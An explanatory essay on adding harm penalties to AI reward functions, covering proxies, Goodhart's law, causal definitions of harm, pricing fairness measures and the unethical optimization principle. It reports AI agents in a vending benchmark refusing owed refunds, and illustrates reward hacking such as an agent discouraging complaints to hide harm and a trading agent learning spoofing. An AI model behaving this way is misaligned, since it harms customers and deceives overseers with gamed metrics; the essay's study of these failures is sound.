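# Penalising measured harm in AI reward functions

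## Rewards, penalties, and the difference between a harm and its proxy

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, a rule called the reward function scores what it did, and training changes the system so that it earns higher scores in future. Developers use this method on game-playing programs, robots and the language models behind chatbots and customer-service agents. Anything the reward function leaves out has no effect on the training. If the function counts closed support tickets but not whether customers owed refunds received them, and refusing refunds closes tickets faster, training will push the system towards refusing them.

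One remedy is to measure the harm and subtract it from the reward. The hard parts are choosing what to measure and knowing whether the measurement still reflects the harm after the model has been trained at length to lower it.

### How a reward shapes a policy

A policy is the trained system's way of choosing actions in each situation. *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2022) uses a thermostat as an example. A plain thermostat follows a fixed policy of turning on the furnace below a certain temperature. A "smart" one uses past readings to change its own settings, for example to heat more in winter. Reinforcement learning works like the smart thermostat, with a reward function that determines which changes count as improvements.

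Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, give the formal version. A policy, written π, assigns a probability to each available action in each state of the world. One run through a task leaves a record of states and actions, and the reward function R gives a number to every step in the record. The sum of those numbers is the return, and the score of the policy is its average return over many runs:

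J(π) = E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T]

Training searches for a policy with a high J, so a reward function in effect ranks all possible policies. Better training gets the system closer to the top of that ranking, but it can't correct a ranking that has the wrong policy at the top.

Programmers hand-code some reward functions as formulas over things the computer can read, such as tickets closed or metres travelled. Other reward functions are learned. Nobody can write a formula for a considerate reply to an upset customer, so developers collect people's ratings of sample replies, train a second model to predict the ratings, and use its predictions as the reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) explains the appeal with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The standard that matters might be how happy the user would be after a few hours of close inspection, but nobody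 can inspect for hours after every training run. Developers can instead train a model on a handful of careful inspections to predict what the inspector would have said about the rest.

Hand-coded and learned reward functions fail in different ways. A hand-coded function contains only what the programmer wrote, so it can leave things out, but anyone who can read code can look for the omissions. A learned function can cover things that nobody knows how to specify, but it copies its raters' blind spots and adds errors of its own. Amodei and colleagues warn that it may assign absurdly high values to some unusual inputs, and training may lead a system to those inputs.

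### Adding a penalty

The penalty enters as one more term in the formula:

R = O − λH

Here O is the task outcome and H is the harm measure, a number computed from records of what happened to people. The penalty weight, λ, is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of measured harm. The product λH is the penalty term.

With λ at zero, harm does not reduce the reward. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation in which an AI agent runs a vending machine for a year, comes close to this case. The agent is told that it will be judged "solely on your bank account balance", while unhappy customers write in to demand costly refunds. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refuses customer refunds and that xAI's Grok 4.7 refuses most of them. An earlier model, Claude Opus 5, reached a then-record average balance of $11,182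 while ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

The customers are simulated, and the goal is in the agent's written instructions rather than in a reward that trained the model, so the parallel is loose. Such a goal also doesn't force bad conduct. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest average balance of all, about $15,500, and Andon Labs had treated the GPT models up to and including Astra as examples of scoring well without misconduct. A goal with no harm term doesn't penalise harm, so whether an agent causes it depends on the rest of the agent's training.

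Now take a refund agent that does learn from a reward. The figures are invented, to keep the arithmetic small. Each ticket comes from one customer, and each resolved ticket earns one point. Under policy A the agent resolves 90 tickets in every hundred and wrongly refuses 10 customers, meaning people to whom the shop really did owe money. Under policy B it takes longer over doubtful cases, resolves 80 tickets and wrongly refuses 1 customer. Without a penalty A wins, 90 to 80. With a penalty on wrongful refusals, the scores per hundred tickets are:

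A: 90 − 10λ

B: 80 − λ

B comes out ahead when 9λ is greater than 10, so when λ is above about 1.11. The weight works as an exchange rate. Moving from B to A gains ten resolved tickets and wrongs nine more customers, and 10/9 is the rate at which that swap breaks even. At λ = 1 the penalty costs A ten whole points and A still wins, 80 to 79. (Real training has far more than two policies to choose from, so a small weight would usually shift behaviour a little. It might still leave most of the harm in place.)

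Paying every claim beats both of these policies. It refuses nobody, resolves everything and scores 100 at any λ. A usable O would have to subtract the money paid to people who weren't entitled to it, which the example leaves out. The example still shows that a penalty on one harm can push a system hard towards another harm that the formula omits.

The delay before a harm is discovered also affects how large the penalty's weight must be. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto describes the standard practice of discounting, which multiplies a reward arriving k steps ahead by γ^(k−1), where γ is at least 0 and less than 1. If γ is 0.99, each ticket is one step, and a wrongful refusal comes to light a hundred tickets later, the penalty counts at about 37% of its full value. The designer then needs a weight of about 3 to get the effect that 1.11 would have without discounting. Barto says discounting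 is used for mathematical convenience, because it is the simplest way to handle tasks with no fixed end. Discounting therefore gives late harms less weight even if nobody decided that they matter less.

Even a correctly weighted penalty doesn't identify which of the system's actions caused the harm. The Center for Human-Compatible AI raises this as a general difficulty with penalty terms, since the system has to work out which action in a sequence was the crucial one. A refund conversation may run to twenty messages, but the penalty reflects only that the customer ended up without the money.

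### From refusals to complaints

The example so far assumes that the designer knows which refusals were wrong. In a real shop, someone would have to go through the tickets and check what the shop owed each customer, which is slow. Complaints are already in the database, so the designer penalises complaints instead of wrong refusals.

A complaint count is a proxy because it usually moves with the harm but is not the harm itself. Suppose one in five wrongly refused customers files a complaint and nobody else does. Policy A then produces 2 complaints per hundred tickets and policy B produces 0.2. Their scores become 90 − 2λ and 80 − 0.2λ, so B scores higher only when λ is above about 5.56.

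That alone would do no damage, because the designer could multiply the old weight by five and get the old ranking back, as long as the share of customers who complain stayed at one in five. But the agent can lower that share if it stops mentioning the complaint form or tells people that the decision is final. Suppose training produces a version of policy A that does this, so that only one in fifty wrongly refused customers complains.

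| Per 100 tickets | Resolved | Wrongly refused | Complaints | Score with λ = 2 on refusals | Score with λ = 6 on complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 90 | 10 | 2 | 70 | 78 |
| Policy B | 80 | 1 | 0.2 | 78 | 78.8 |
| Policy A, complaints discouraged | 90 | 10 | 0.2 | 70 | 88.8 |

Discouraging complaints gains the agent nothing when the penalty is on refusals, but it is the agent's best option when the penalty is on complaints. The new version produces the same number of complaints as B and resolves ten more tickets, so it scores higher than B at every value of λ.

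Raising the weight when a harm persists makes the incentive worse here. Discouraging complaints removes 1.8 of them per hundred tickets under policy A, which is worth 10.8 points at λ = 6 and 18 points at λ = 10. Careful refunds would score higher again only at a weight above about 56, and the best-scoring policy would then be a version of B that also discourages complaints. Discouraging complaints is a form of gaming, which means lowering the measured harm without lowering the harm itself. Every form of gaming depends on a gap between the measure and the harm it stands for. Gaming is hard for the designer to notice here because the dashboard shows complaints falling by nine-tenths.

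### Harms, proxies and rules of thumb

A designer can also penalise breaches of a rule of thumb about good behaviour, which are neither the harm itself nor a proxy for it. For the refund agent, a sensible rule might be "never refuse a customer without quoting the refund terms". This rule concerns what the agent does, regardless of what then happens to the customer. Under policy A, the agent can quote the terms to all ten people it wrongly refuses and incur no penalty.

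Many penalties in the research literature apply to a proxy for harm. The Center for Human-Compatible AI gives the example of a robot that loses reward for carrying a glass of water over sensitive equipment. Carrying the glass does no damage in itself, but the water could spill. The penalty is useful if less carrying leads to less spilling, which it probably does in that room.

Sutton and Barto advise in their textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, that a goal should specify what to achieve and leave open how to achieve it. Knox and colleagues reviewed published reward functions for self-driving cars and found that 13 of 19 publications went against this advice by rewarding or penalising ways of driving as well as the results. One function penalised changing lanes. A car that changes lanes less probably drives more calmly most of the time, but the penalty also discourages it from moving away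 from an erratic driver.

Designers add rules of thumb to a reward function to give the system feedback at every step. The outcomes that matter in a drive, or in a refund dispute, often arrive at the end, and a system that gets no feedback until then learns slowly. Knox and colleagues warn that the faster learning is easy to see, while the designer may never find out that the added rule has changed which policy scores highest.

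They also answer the objection that there is no reason to single out proxies and rules of thumb, since any term in a reward function can be outweighed by the others. Their example is fuel cost. Penalising it gives a car a reason not to accelerate, even where accelerating would avoid a crash. But people care about both fuel and crashes, so if the weights are right, giving up some of one for more of the other is what the designer wanted. When a system gives up real results to score better on a rule of thumb, it gains something nobody wanted. The same reasoning applies to the refund example. If λ is right and H counts wrongful refusals, a system that accepts one more of them in return for enough extra resolved tickets is making a trade that the designer accepted in setting λ. If the system instead cuts complaints by hiding the form, nobody benefits.

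The line between a harm and a proxy is less clear than the example suggests. "Wrongly refused" is also an entry in a record, and it depends on someone's judgement of what the shop owed. Every H is a measurement, and these measurements differ in how far they can drift from the customer's actual loss and how much of that drift the agent can cause.

### Earlier statements of the problem

The worry is older than machine learning. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once authorities use them for control. In its usual form, Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

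Amodei and colleagues applied the point to AI safety. In their example, a cleaning robot's success normally correlates with how much bleach it uses, so a designer rewards bleach use, and the robot pours bleach down the drain. They called this kind of failure reward hacking and described causes other than Goodhart's law. For instance, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess can earn its reward by closing its eyes.

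"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treats reward hacking and negative side effects as separate problems. Reward hacking is a danger for harms that the reward function includes, while side effects are harms it leaves out. For example, a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way. The designer can subtract points for breaking the vase, but a room contains many things that a robot might break, and it may not be feasible to list and penalise them all.

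People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do with H. Some would weigh the harm against other gains, as λ does here. Others would set a limit that no gain elsewhere can justify exceeding, penalise only what a program can check, or score harm with a model of human judgement. A fifth group would keep the measure out of training and use it for audits. Their choice depends largely on whether they think a penalised measure still tracks the harm, and on what they think happens to the harms that nobody measured.

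## Deciding what counts as harm and how to count it

All five views need a measure of harm. In the refund example, H was the number of customers the agent wrongly refused. That count treats a refused $5 refund the same as a refused $500 one, and it leaves out anyone who gave up before opening a ticket. A designer has to decide how to handle such cases, and the decision can change which of two policies looks more harmful.

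### Who counts, how much, and for how long

Suppose one policy wrongly refuses ten customers $10 each, and another refuses a single customer $200. The first policy is ten times as harmful if H is measured in people affected, but the second is twice as harmful if H is measured in dollars. Neither measure reflects how much the money mattered to the person who lost it. The designer could scale each loss by the customer's income, but the shop would have to find out what its customers earn.

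Refund records miss some harms. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Potential Harms of Automated Decision-making*, a chart from a privacy think tank, separates harms to individuals from harms to groups, and unlawful acts from acts that are usually legal but seem unfair. The individual harms it lists include emotional distress from a decision based on incorrect data. A customer who argues for an hour before getting her $40 refund may have suffered that kind of harm, but the refund count records no harm to her.

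The measured harm also depends on how long the count runs. A bank may reverse a charge two months after the agent wrongly refused to refund it. If the shop stops counting harm from each ticket after thirty days, that case never enters H. Such a cut-off removes late penalties entirely, while discounting only shrinks them. In lending, a loan that helps an applicant today can harm her next year by lowering her credit score if she defaults. *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards* (Blandin and Kash, 2024) builds on earlier research which found that making each lending decision fair by itself does not guarantee fair results over time.

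### Worse off than what?

Whether there is any harm to penalise depends on the baseline. Suppose a shop owes a customer $40 and its agent refuses to pay her. She is $40 worse off than if the shop paid its debts, but no worse off than if it never answered its email.

The most widely accepted definition in philosophy is the counterfactual comparative account, on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this account into a formula. For outcomes that one can list, it reads:

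h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}, summed over y*

Here a is the action the system took, x is the circumstances and y is what happened. The baseline is a default action, ā, and y* is an outcome that might have followed from it. P is the probability that y* would have happened, given everything known about what did happen. U is the person's utility, a number for how well off she is. The "max" sets the difference to zero wherever the default would have left her no better off, so a benefit in one possible case can't cancel a harm in another. If the refund agent's default is to pay what the shop owes, and utility is measured in dollars, the harm to the refused customer is 40 and the harm to a refused customer who was owed nothing is 0.

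An appendix to *Counterfactual harm* uses two cases to show how much a judgement of harm depends on the default action, ā. In the first, Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs. He would have liked them, but most people would say that she failed to benefit him, not that she harmed him, so the natural default is that she gives him nothing. In the second, Alice is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs. The natural default is then that she hands them over, so the same inaction harms him. Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default and leave the choice to whoever is asking the question.

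Like the clerk, the refund agent can take its baseline from the terms of sale, which is a large part of why refunds make a convenient example. Most systems have no such document. If a tutoring program explains algebra badly, its pupil might be worse off than with a good tutor, about as well off as with a textbook, and better off than with no help, and there is no contract to determine which comparison to use. Penalties on side effects in general have the same problem.

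### Equal recovery rates, unequal harm

Averages can hide harm completely. Richens and colleagues describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. If the allergy is unrelated to a patient's chance of recovering unaided, the numbers come out like this:

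| Per 100 patients | Recover | Recover only because of the treatment | Die only because of the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50 | – | – |
| Treatment 1 | 80 | 30 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 80 | 40 | 10 |

Treatment 2 kills twenty patients, of whom ten would have died anyway, so its expected harm compared with no treatment is 0.1 per patient. The expected harm of treatment 1 is zero. Both treatments raise recovery by 30 in a hundred, because treatment 2 saves 40 patients and kills 10 who would have lived, while treatment 1 saves 30 and kills none. Richens and colleagues prove that the expected gain over the default action always equals expected benefit minus expected harm. A system that maximises the average will therefore accept causing ten more deaths in exchange for ten more rescues. Their remedy is to maximise U − λh, which has the same form as R = O − λH in the refund example.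 Any λ above zero makes treatment 1 score higher.

Nobody can observe the ten deaths in the last column. A trial shows what happened to patients who got the drug and to different patients who didn't, but never both outcomes for one person. Recovery rates of 50% and 80% are compatible with the drug harming anywhere from 0 to 20 patients in a hundred. To narrow that range, the designer needs a causal model of why patients recover, and the accuracy of the harm figure depends on that model.

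Richens and colleagues tried the method on doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a model fitted to pooled data from randomised trials and a default dose of zero. The best dose was 19.3 mg a day without a harm penalty and 17.3 mg with λ at 100. Near the best dose, small gains in average improvement came with large increases in expected harm, so a lower dose could remove 90% of the expected harm while giving up only 2% of the effect. Utility in this model measures only the reduction in symptoms. "Harm" therefore means that a patient's symptoms would have improved more without the drug, and it does not include side effects.

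A penalty on bad or risky outcomes doesn't need a causal model, but it can't always replace a penalty on harm. Richens and colleagues give an example in which Alice has $80 in the stock market, with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by anything up to 20, cancel it and give her $80 back, or make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, whatever the weight λ on the penalty, and at high weights it cancels the investment. The penalty counts the market's fluctuations against the assistant even though it didn't cause them. An assistant that penalises harm, compared with leaving the investment alone, makes the trade once λ passes about 12. Below that it multiplies Alice's investment by 20, so λ still has to be chosen sensibly even with the right definition of harm.

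They also prove a more general result about factual objectives, their term for rewards that depend only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome. Under mild conditions, for every such reward there is some change in the environment after which maximising it leads to needlessly harmful actions, even if developers retrain the system in the changed environment. (An action is needlessly harmful if another one would do at least as well on average and cause less harm.) The result covers rewards learned from human feedback. It establishes only that such a change exists, not how likely it is. A count of wrongful refusals avoids much of this trouble because the designer can work out from the terms of sale what the default action would have delivered, whereas a count of complaints includes no such comparison.

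### A rival definition

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, agree that a definition of harm needs a causal model and a default. Their default is a level of well-being, written d, where Richens and colleagues use an action. On their account an action harms a person if:

1. the outcome leaves her below d, and
2. the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

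They add a third condition for "strict" harm, which is that the alternative would not in fact have left her even worse off.

Tipping shows how d can determine whether an action counts as harm, even when the action and its effects are the same. A diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

The technical meaning of "caused" here matters when two things could each have produced the loss. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses a refund, and a faulty fraud filter would have blocked the payment later anyway. The customer would have no money even if the agent had approved the refund, so the refusal did no harm under a plain comparison of the two outcomes. Beckers and colleagues let the analyst hold some facts fixed as they actually were, in this case that the filter blocked nothing, and ask what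 an approval would have done. The customer would have got her money, so the refusal caused the loss. Richens and colleagues reach the same answer by measuring harm only along the direct path from the agent's action to the customer. Beckers and colleagues object that this method has no principle for choosing paths, so the modeller can tailor the result.

Whether harm is strict also depends on which alternatives the model includes. In one of Beckers and colleagues' examples, a self-driving car avoids a stationary car ahead by steering into the safety fence, injuring Bob, the driver. Alerting Bob would have given him ten seconds to react, but the crash was eight seconds away. The manufacturer compares steering into the fence with doing nothing, which would have injured Bob much more severely. On that comparison, the car harmed him but did not strictly harm him. Bob claims he could have swerved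 clear if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the model includes that option, the harm is strict. The definition can't settle who is right, but it shows that they disagree about which alternatives were available.

The two groups disagree most directly about accidents. In one example, a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes the standard drug, and the patient has a terrible and very rare reaction. Beckers and colleagues argue that the obvious default action is the one the doctor took, so under Richens and colleagues' definition the doctor did no harm, even though the patient was plainly harmed. Richens and colleagues reply that the default action is only a point of comparison and needn't be the recommended one. If the default is no treatment, their definition counts the reaction as harm.

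Richens and colleagues object that Beckers and colleagues compare an action with every alternative and count the worst case. Treatment 1 then becomes harmful, because some patients who die on it would have lived on treatment 2. Richens and colleagues would rather say that treatment 1 is less beneficial for those patients. By the figures in their appendix, 16 patients in a hundred would die on treatment 1 but live on treatment 2, and the same number would die on treatment 2 but live on treatment 1. The two treatments therefore tie again under a simple count of deaths that another option would have prevented.

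They also point to losses that someone else compensates for. If a thief takes Bob's money and a friend then gives him the same amount, Bob ends up at his default level, so the first condition fails and the theft counts as harmless. The same applies to a wrongly refused customer whose bank later reverses the charge.

The choice of definition for a reward function may depend on which is easier to compute. Beckers and colleagues' definition requires searching through alternative actions and through sets of facts to hold fixed. They concede that this is intractable in general but expect real cases to involve few variables. That expectation seems fair for a single refund decision but doubtful for a twenty-message conversation. Richens and colleagues' formula is easier to compute once there is a causal model, so it looks like the better candidate for training. Beckers and colleagues' definition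 may be more useful for working out afterwards what went wrong in one case.

### When the harm is an unfair price

A refund can be compared with a written statement of what the shop owed, but a price of $9 has no obvious baseline. Regulators sometimes supply one. British insurance rules, for example, compare a renewing customer's price with a new customer's. More often, people complain that others paid less. *Learning Fair Demand Models* (Elmachtoub, Kim and Tan, 2026) cites field experiments on the grocery platform Instacart in which prices for the same products, from the same store at the same time, varied between customers.

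Designers can make that comparison between individuals or between groups. *Individual Fairness in Feature-Based Pricing for Monopoly Markets* (2022) compares individuals, limiting the price difference between two customers to a multiple of how different they are. Somebody then has to decide how different any two customers are. The paper also proves that, in some markets, the seller can lose an arbitrarily large amount of revenue under this limit.

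Group measures compare averages, so the designer must choose what to average. Suppose members of one group will pay up to $10 for a product and members of another up to $4. At a single price of $6, only the first group buys. At prices of $6 for the first group and $3 for the second, everyone buys, but the prices are unequal. At a single price of $3, both prices and purchases are equal, but members of the first group pay $7 less than their limit and members of the second only $1 less. Economists call the difference between a buyer's limit and the price consumer surplus. *Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets* (Thibodeau, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 proof that prices, demand, surplus and the valuations of people who don't buy cannot all be equal across groups at once.

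### Jain's index and a pricing experiment

Maestre, Duque and colleagues (2018), from the data group of the Spanish bank BBVA, made an early attempt to put price fairness into a reward. In *Reinforcement Learning for Fair Dynamic Pricing*, they trained a pricing agent on simulated customers. The work is dated and used a very small network, but it is simple enough to follow from the definition of the harm to the results.

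They called a policy fair if it gave similar prices to different groups, and they measured this with Jain's index, which engineers use to describe how evenly the users of a computer network share its capacity. For n groups with average prices g₁ to gₙ:

J = (g₁ + … + gₙ)² / (n · (g₁² + … + gₙ²))

The index is 1 when all the averages are equal and falls towards 1/n as one group's average grows much larger than the others. For prices of 2 and 4 it is 36/40, or 0.90. For prices of 7 and 9 it is 256/260, or 0.985. The gap is 2 in both cases, but the more expensive pair gets a fairer score because the index depends on ratios. An agent could therefore improve its score by raising every price by the same amount.

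Maestre and colleagues noticed this and replaced each price with its distance below the highest allowed price. If the maximum is 10, prices of 2 and 4 become 8 and 6, which score 0.98, while prices of 7 and 9 become 3 and 1, which score 0.80. This "rotated" index gives the cheaper pair the higher score, as they wanted, but it also makes the score depend on the maximum price. If the maximum rises to 20, the same two pairs score 0.997 and 0.993, although customers pay the same prices.

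The reward had two parts, one for price and one for fairness:

r = β_p · exp(−(p − p_t)²/σ_p) + β_f · exp(−(f − f_t)²/σ_f)

Here p is the price obtained, f is the rotated index, p_t and f_t are their targets, and the β's are weights. Each part of the reward is a bell curve that peaks at its target, so this is not a plain subtraction like R = O − λH. With a fairness target of 0.90, a policy that reaches 1.0 gets less reward from the fairness part than one that stops at 0.90. Far from the target the curve is nearly flat, so small improvements there add almost nothing to the reward.

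The simulation had four groups. Group 1 would accept fairly high prices, and group 2 only low ones. Members of group 3 were more likely to buy as the price rose, as if they took a high price as a sign of quality, and group 4 didn't react to price.

| What the reward included | Expected revenue | Fairness | Offers rejected | Average prices, groups 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price only | 2485 | 0.62 | 10% | 5.8, 2.0, 9.5, 9.8 |
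| Price and a fairness target of 0.75 | 2249 | 0.76 | 11% | 5.5, 2.1, 8.5, 6.6 |
| Price and a fairness target of 0.90 | 2031 | 0.88 | 11% | 5.6, 2.0, 6.6, 6.8 |
| Fairness only | 995 | 0.99 | 25% | 2.7, 2.9, 2.6, 2.7 |
| Neither (random prices) | 1179 | 0.97 | 31% | 5.4, 5.5, 5.4, 5.5 |

Raising fairness from 0.62 to 0.88 cost 18% of revenue, and raising it further to 0.99 cost half of the remaining revenue. On the study's own terms, this is encouraging, since a seller could get most of the available fairness at a fairly low cost.

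The last row is more troubling because random prices score 0.97, close to perfect, even though customers turn down 31% of the offers. The score is high because the average price is the same for every group and the index doesn't depend on whether anybody buys. By this measure, a group that can't afford the product is treated as fairly as one that can. The study's acceptance formula implies that group 2 rejects more than 60% of evenly spread random prices, while group 1 rejects only about a quarter.

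Thibodeau and colleagues use a measure that does count exclusion. They compare the share of each group that opts out of the market, and they count the market as fair when the largest gap between any two groups is small. They acknowledge that this measure is also flawed, because if everyone opts out, the gap is zero and the score is perfect. They therefore multiply the fairness score by the firms' average profit after tax, so that an empty market scores zero.

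They used that product as the reward to train an AI regulator that taxes firms according to how unequally each firm serves different groups. In simulated markets for health insurance and consumer credit, the tax raised fairness by up to 16% compared with no regulation. They also proved that if no firm's own gap exceeds ε, the opt-out gap across n firms is at most nε. With five firms and an ε of 0.05, the market-wide gap could still be as large as 0.25.

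### Levelling down

An empty market with a perfect score is the extreme case of levelling down, where a gap closes because the better-off group loses. Levelling down can also happen with refunds. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 10% of customers who write in Spanish and 2% of those who write in English, and the designer penalises the eight-point gap. The agent can close it by wrongly refusing fewer Spanish speakers or more English speakers. If refusals close tickets faster, refusing more English speakers earns more reward.

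Maestre and colleagues' fairness-only run contains a partial case. Three groups paid much less than before, but the average price for group 2, which had been paying the least, rose from 2.0 to 2.9. By the acceptance formula, that would raise the share of group 2 refusing the offer from about 10% to 24%. (Most of the overall rise in rejections probably came from group 3, whose simulated members distrust low prices.)

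*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) connects the problem to an old objection in moral philosophy, that someone who cares only about equality must prefer a world where everyone is equally badly off to one where some people are better off than others. In an overloaded lifeboat, such a person would let every passenger die rather than throw anyone overboard. Few people hold that view, but a reward function that penalises only the gap implements it.

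Blandin and Kash's proposal is to reward the groups' welfare as well as penalising the gap between them. In simplified form, with D for the decision-maker's own gain and Y₀ and Y₁ for how well the two groups do, their reward is:

R = w_D · D + w_Q · (Y₀ + Y₁) − w_F · |Y₁ − Y₀|

The w's are weights. When w_Q and w_F both equal w, the second and third terms sum to 2w · min(Y₀, Y₁), because the sum of two numbers minus the gap between them is twice the smaller one. This part of the reward therefore increases only when the worse-off group improves, and pulling down the better-off group or raising it further adds nothing. Blandin and Kash prove that with equal weights, the disadvantaged group never ends up worse off than under a purely profit-seeking policy.

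They tested the reward on a small simulated lending problem, where a group's welfare was its credit score. They compared the results with those of a lender that maximises profit while keeping the gap in average scores between qualified applicants from the two groups under a limit. When repaying a loan strained the disadvantaged group's finances, this lender's best policy was to lower the advantaged group's scores by making poor lending decisions for it. Both groups ended up worse off than under pure profit-seeking, and overall equality did not improve. Several versions of the combined reward left both groups better off.

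The theorem supports the design better than the experiment does, because the simulation had two groups, two rounds of lending and three possible credit scores. "No harm" means no worse than under a baseline lender that seeks only profit, so the guarantee is weak if that lender already treats a group badly. Blandin and Kash show that a designer can use another policy as the baseline.

### Where fairness enters the pricing process

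Elmachtoub and colleagues compare equalising the groups with helping the worst-off, an aim they call Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls. They also ask at which stage a seller should apply either aim. Sellers who use machine learning usually estimate how demand responds to price and then choose the most profitable prices, and they can account for fairness at either stage.

A common approach in machine learning is to make the model equally accurate for every group, which is easy to measure but only distantly related to what customers pay. In one two-group model, full or partial equality can be achieved in two ways, one that helps consumers and one that hurts them. If the seller picks between them at random, requiring a small degree of equality lowers expected consumer surplus.

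Applying fairness directly to prices or purchases works better, but the best step at which to apply it depends on the fairness measure. When the groups are of similar size and have paid similar prices in the past, consumers gain more from equal prices if the seller builds the requirement into the demand estimates. They gain more from equal purchases if the seller applies the requirement when setting prices. In a case study with real data on vaccination against tick-borne encephalitis, with groups defined by income, requiring equal purchases when setting prices gave higher profit, consumer surplus and total welfare than building the requirement into the estimates. For the other fairness measures, neither step was clearly better. With the Rawlsian aim, both steps give the same result, and under some conditions profit and consumer surplus both rise.

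These group measures all assume that the seller knows which group each buyer belongs to. A price gap gives buyers a reason to hide their group, and *Fairness-aware Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers* (2025) studies pricing when they do. If enough buyers pose as members of the group charged less, a fairness score computed from the recorded labels will poorly reflect what each group actually pays.

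## The case for giving harm a price in the reward

A designer who has chosen a harm measure can subtract a penalty for harm from the reward, as the term λH does in the refund example. People who favour this approach expect a system without such a penalty to cause harm whenever doing so increases its reward, even if nobody wants it to. Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *‘Hard AI Crime’*, describe an AI trading agent whose only goal is to make money. It learns from market data and the results of its earlier trades, and it may find that the best strategy is spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders it intends to cancel. The agent would harm those traders without malice, because their losses don't count in the quantity it maximises.

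If an agent picks whatever scores highest, subtracting a penalty for manipulation from the score should change what it picks. Nerantzi and Sartor borrow this idea from the economic theory of crime, in which people break the law when the expected gain is larger than the expected punishment. Critics of that theory say real people aren't so calculating, and that it is wrong to use a person as a means of deterring crime. Nerantzi and Sartor reply that neither criticism applies to an AI agent, because it is built to maximise a number and, in their view, has no moral rights.

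Penalising each unit of harm also gives the agent a reason to keep reducing it at every level. Under R = O − λH, the agent gains λ for each wrongful refusal it avoids, however few remain. A limit of five wrongful refusals per hundred tickets gives it no reason to go from five to four.

### The unethical optimization principle

Beale, Battey and colleagues (2020) worked out in *An unethical optimization principle* how strongly a search for profit favours harmful strategies. One of their examples is a 2018 newspaper test in which several British motor insurers quoted appreciably higher premiums to a fictitious driver called Mohammed Smith than to an otherwise identical John Smith. An AI that sets premiums can choose from a vast number of pricing rules, some of which discriminate by name.

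Beale and colleagues write the company's true return from a strategy as:

T = A − C + Q

A is the apparent return, which the AI maximises. C is the cost that other people may later impose through fines, compensation or boycotts if they find out about the strategy. C is zero for ethical strategies, and the AI doesn't know its value when choosing a strategy. Q covers ordinary forecasting errors.

Rearranging the formula gives A = (T − Q) + C. If ethical and unethical strategies are equally good when judged by T − Q, the unethical ones will look better on average, by the average cost that A leaves out. Under mild conditions their apparent returns also vary more, because C differs from one unethical strategy to the next. Beale and colleagues call the difference in averages Δ and write the ratio of the two spreads as 1 + γ.

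The AI picks the strategy with the highest A, so it picks unethical ones more often than chance would. Let η be the share of available strategies that are unethical and p_U the probability that the chosen one is. The unethical odds ratio, written with the Greek capital upsilon, compares the two:

Υ = [p_U / (1 − p_U)] ÷ [η / (1 − η)]

When Υ is 1, the AI is no more likely to choose an unethical strategy than if it picked at random. If 5% of strategies are unethical, the odds of picking one at random are 1 to 19. With Υ at 10, the odds become 10 to 19, a probability of about 0.35. If only 1% are unethical, the same Υ gives a probability of about 0.09.

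The size of Υ depends on how quickly very high returns become rare. A normal distribution, or bell curve, has thin tails, which means that very high returns become rare very fast. Suppose the apparent returns of ethical strategies are normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and those of unethical strategies have the same spread but an average of 0.5.

| Apparent return above | Ethical strategies, per million | Unethical strategies, per million | Ratio |
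|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22,750 | 66,807 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 1,350 | 6,210 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 32 | 233 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 3.4 | 12 |

As the AI searches more strategies, the best return it finds rises, and the advantage of the unethical strategies grows with that return. The ratio has no upper limit, so p_U approaches one as the number of strategies grows, however small η is. A larger spread among the unethical strategies (a positive γ) has the same effect. However, p_U can approach one slowly. In Beale and colleagues' numerical experiments with normal returns, Υ grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of strategies.

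Fat tails limit the ratio Υ. In a Pareto distribution, which economists often use for wealth, the share of ethical strategies with a return above x is x^(−ν), where a smaller ν means a fatter tail. Multiplying the returns of unethical strategies by 1 + γ makes the share of them above x equal to (x/(1+γ))^(−ν), which is (1+γ)^ν times as large at every x. Υ therefore settles at (1+γ)^ν, no matter how far out the search goes. With ν at 7, that is about 1.4 for γ = 0.05 and about 17 for γ = 0.5. With Υ at 17, a 5% share of unethical strategies would still mean a 47% chance of choosing one.

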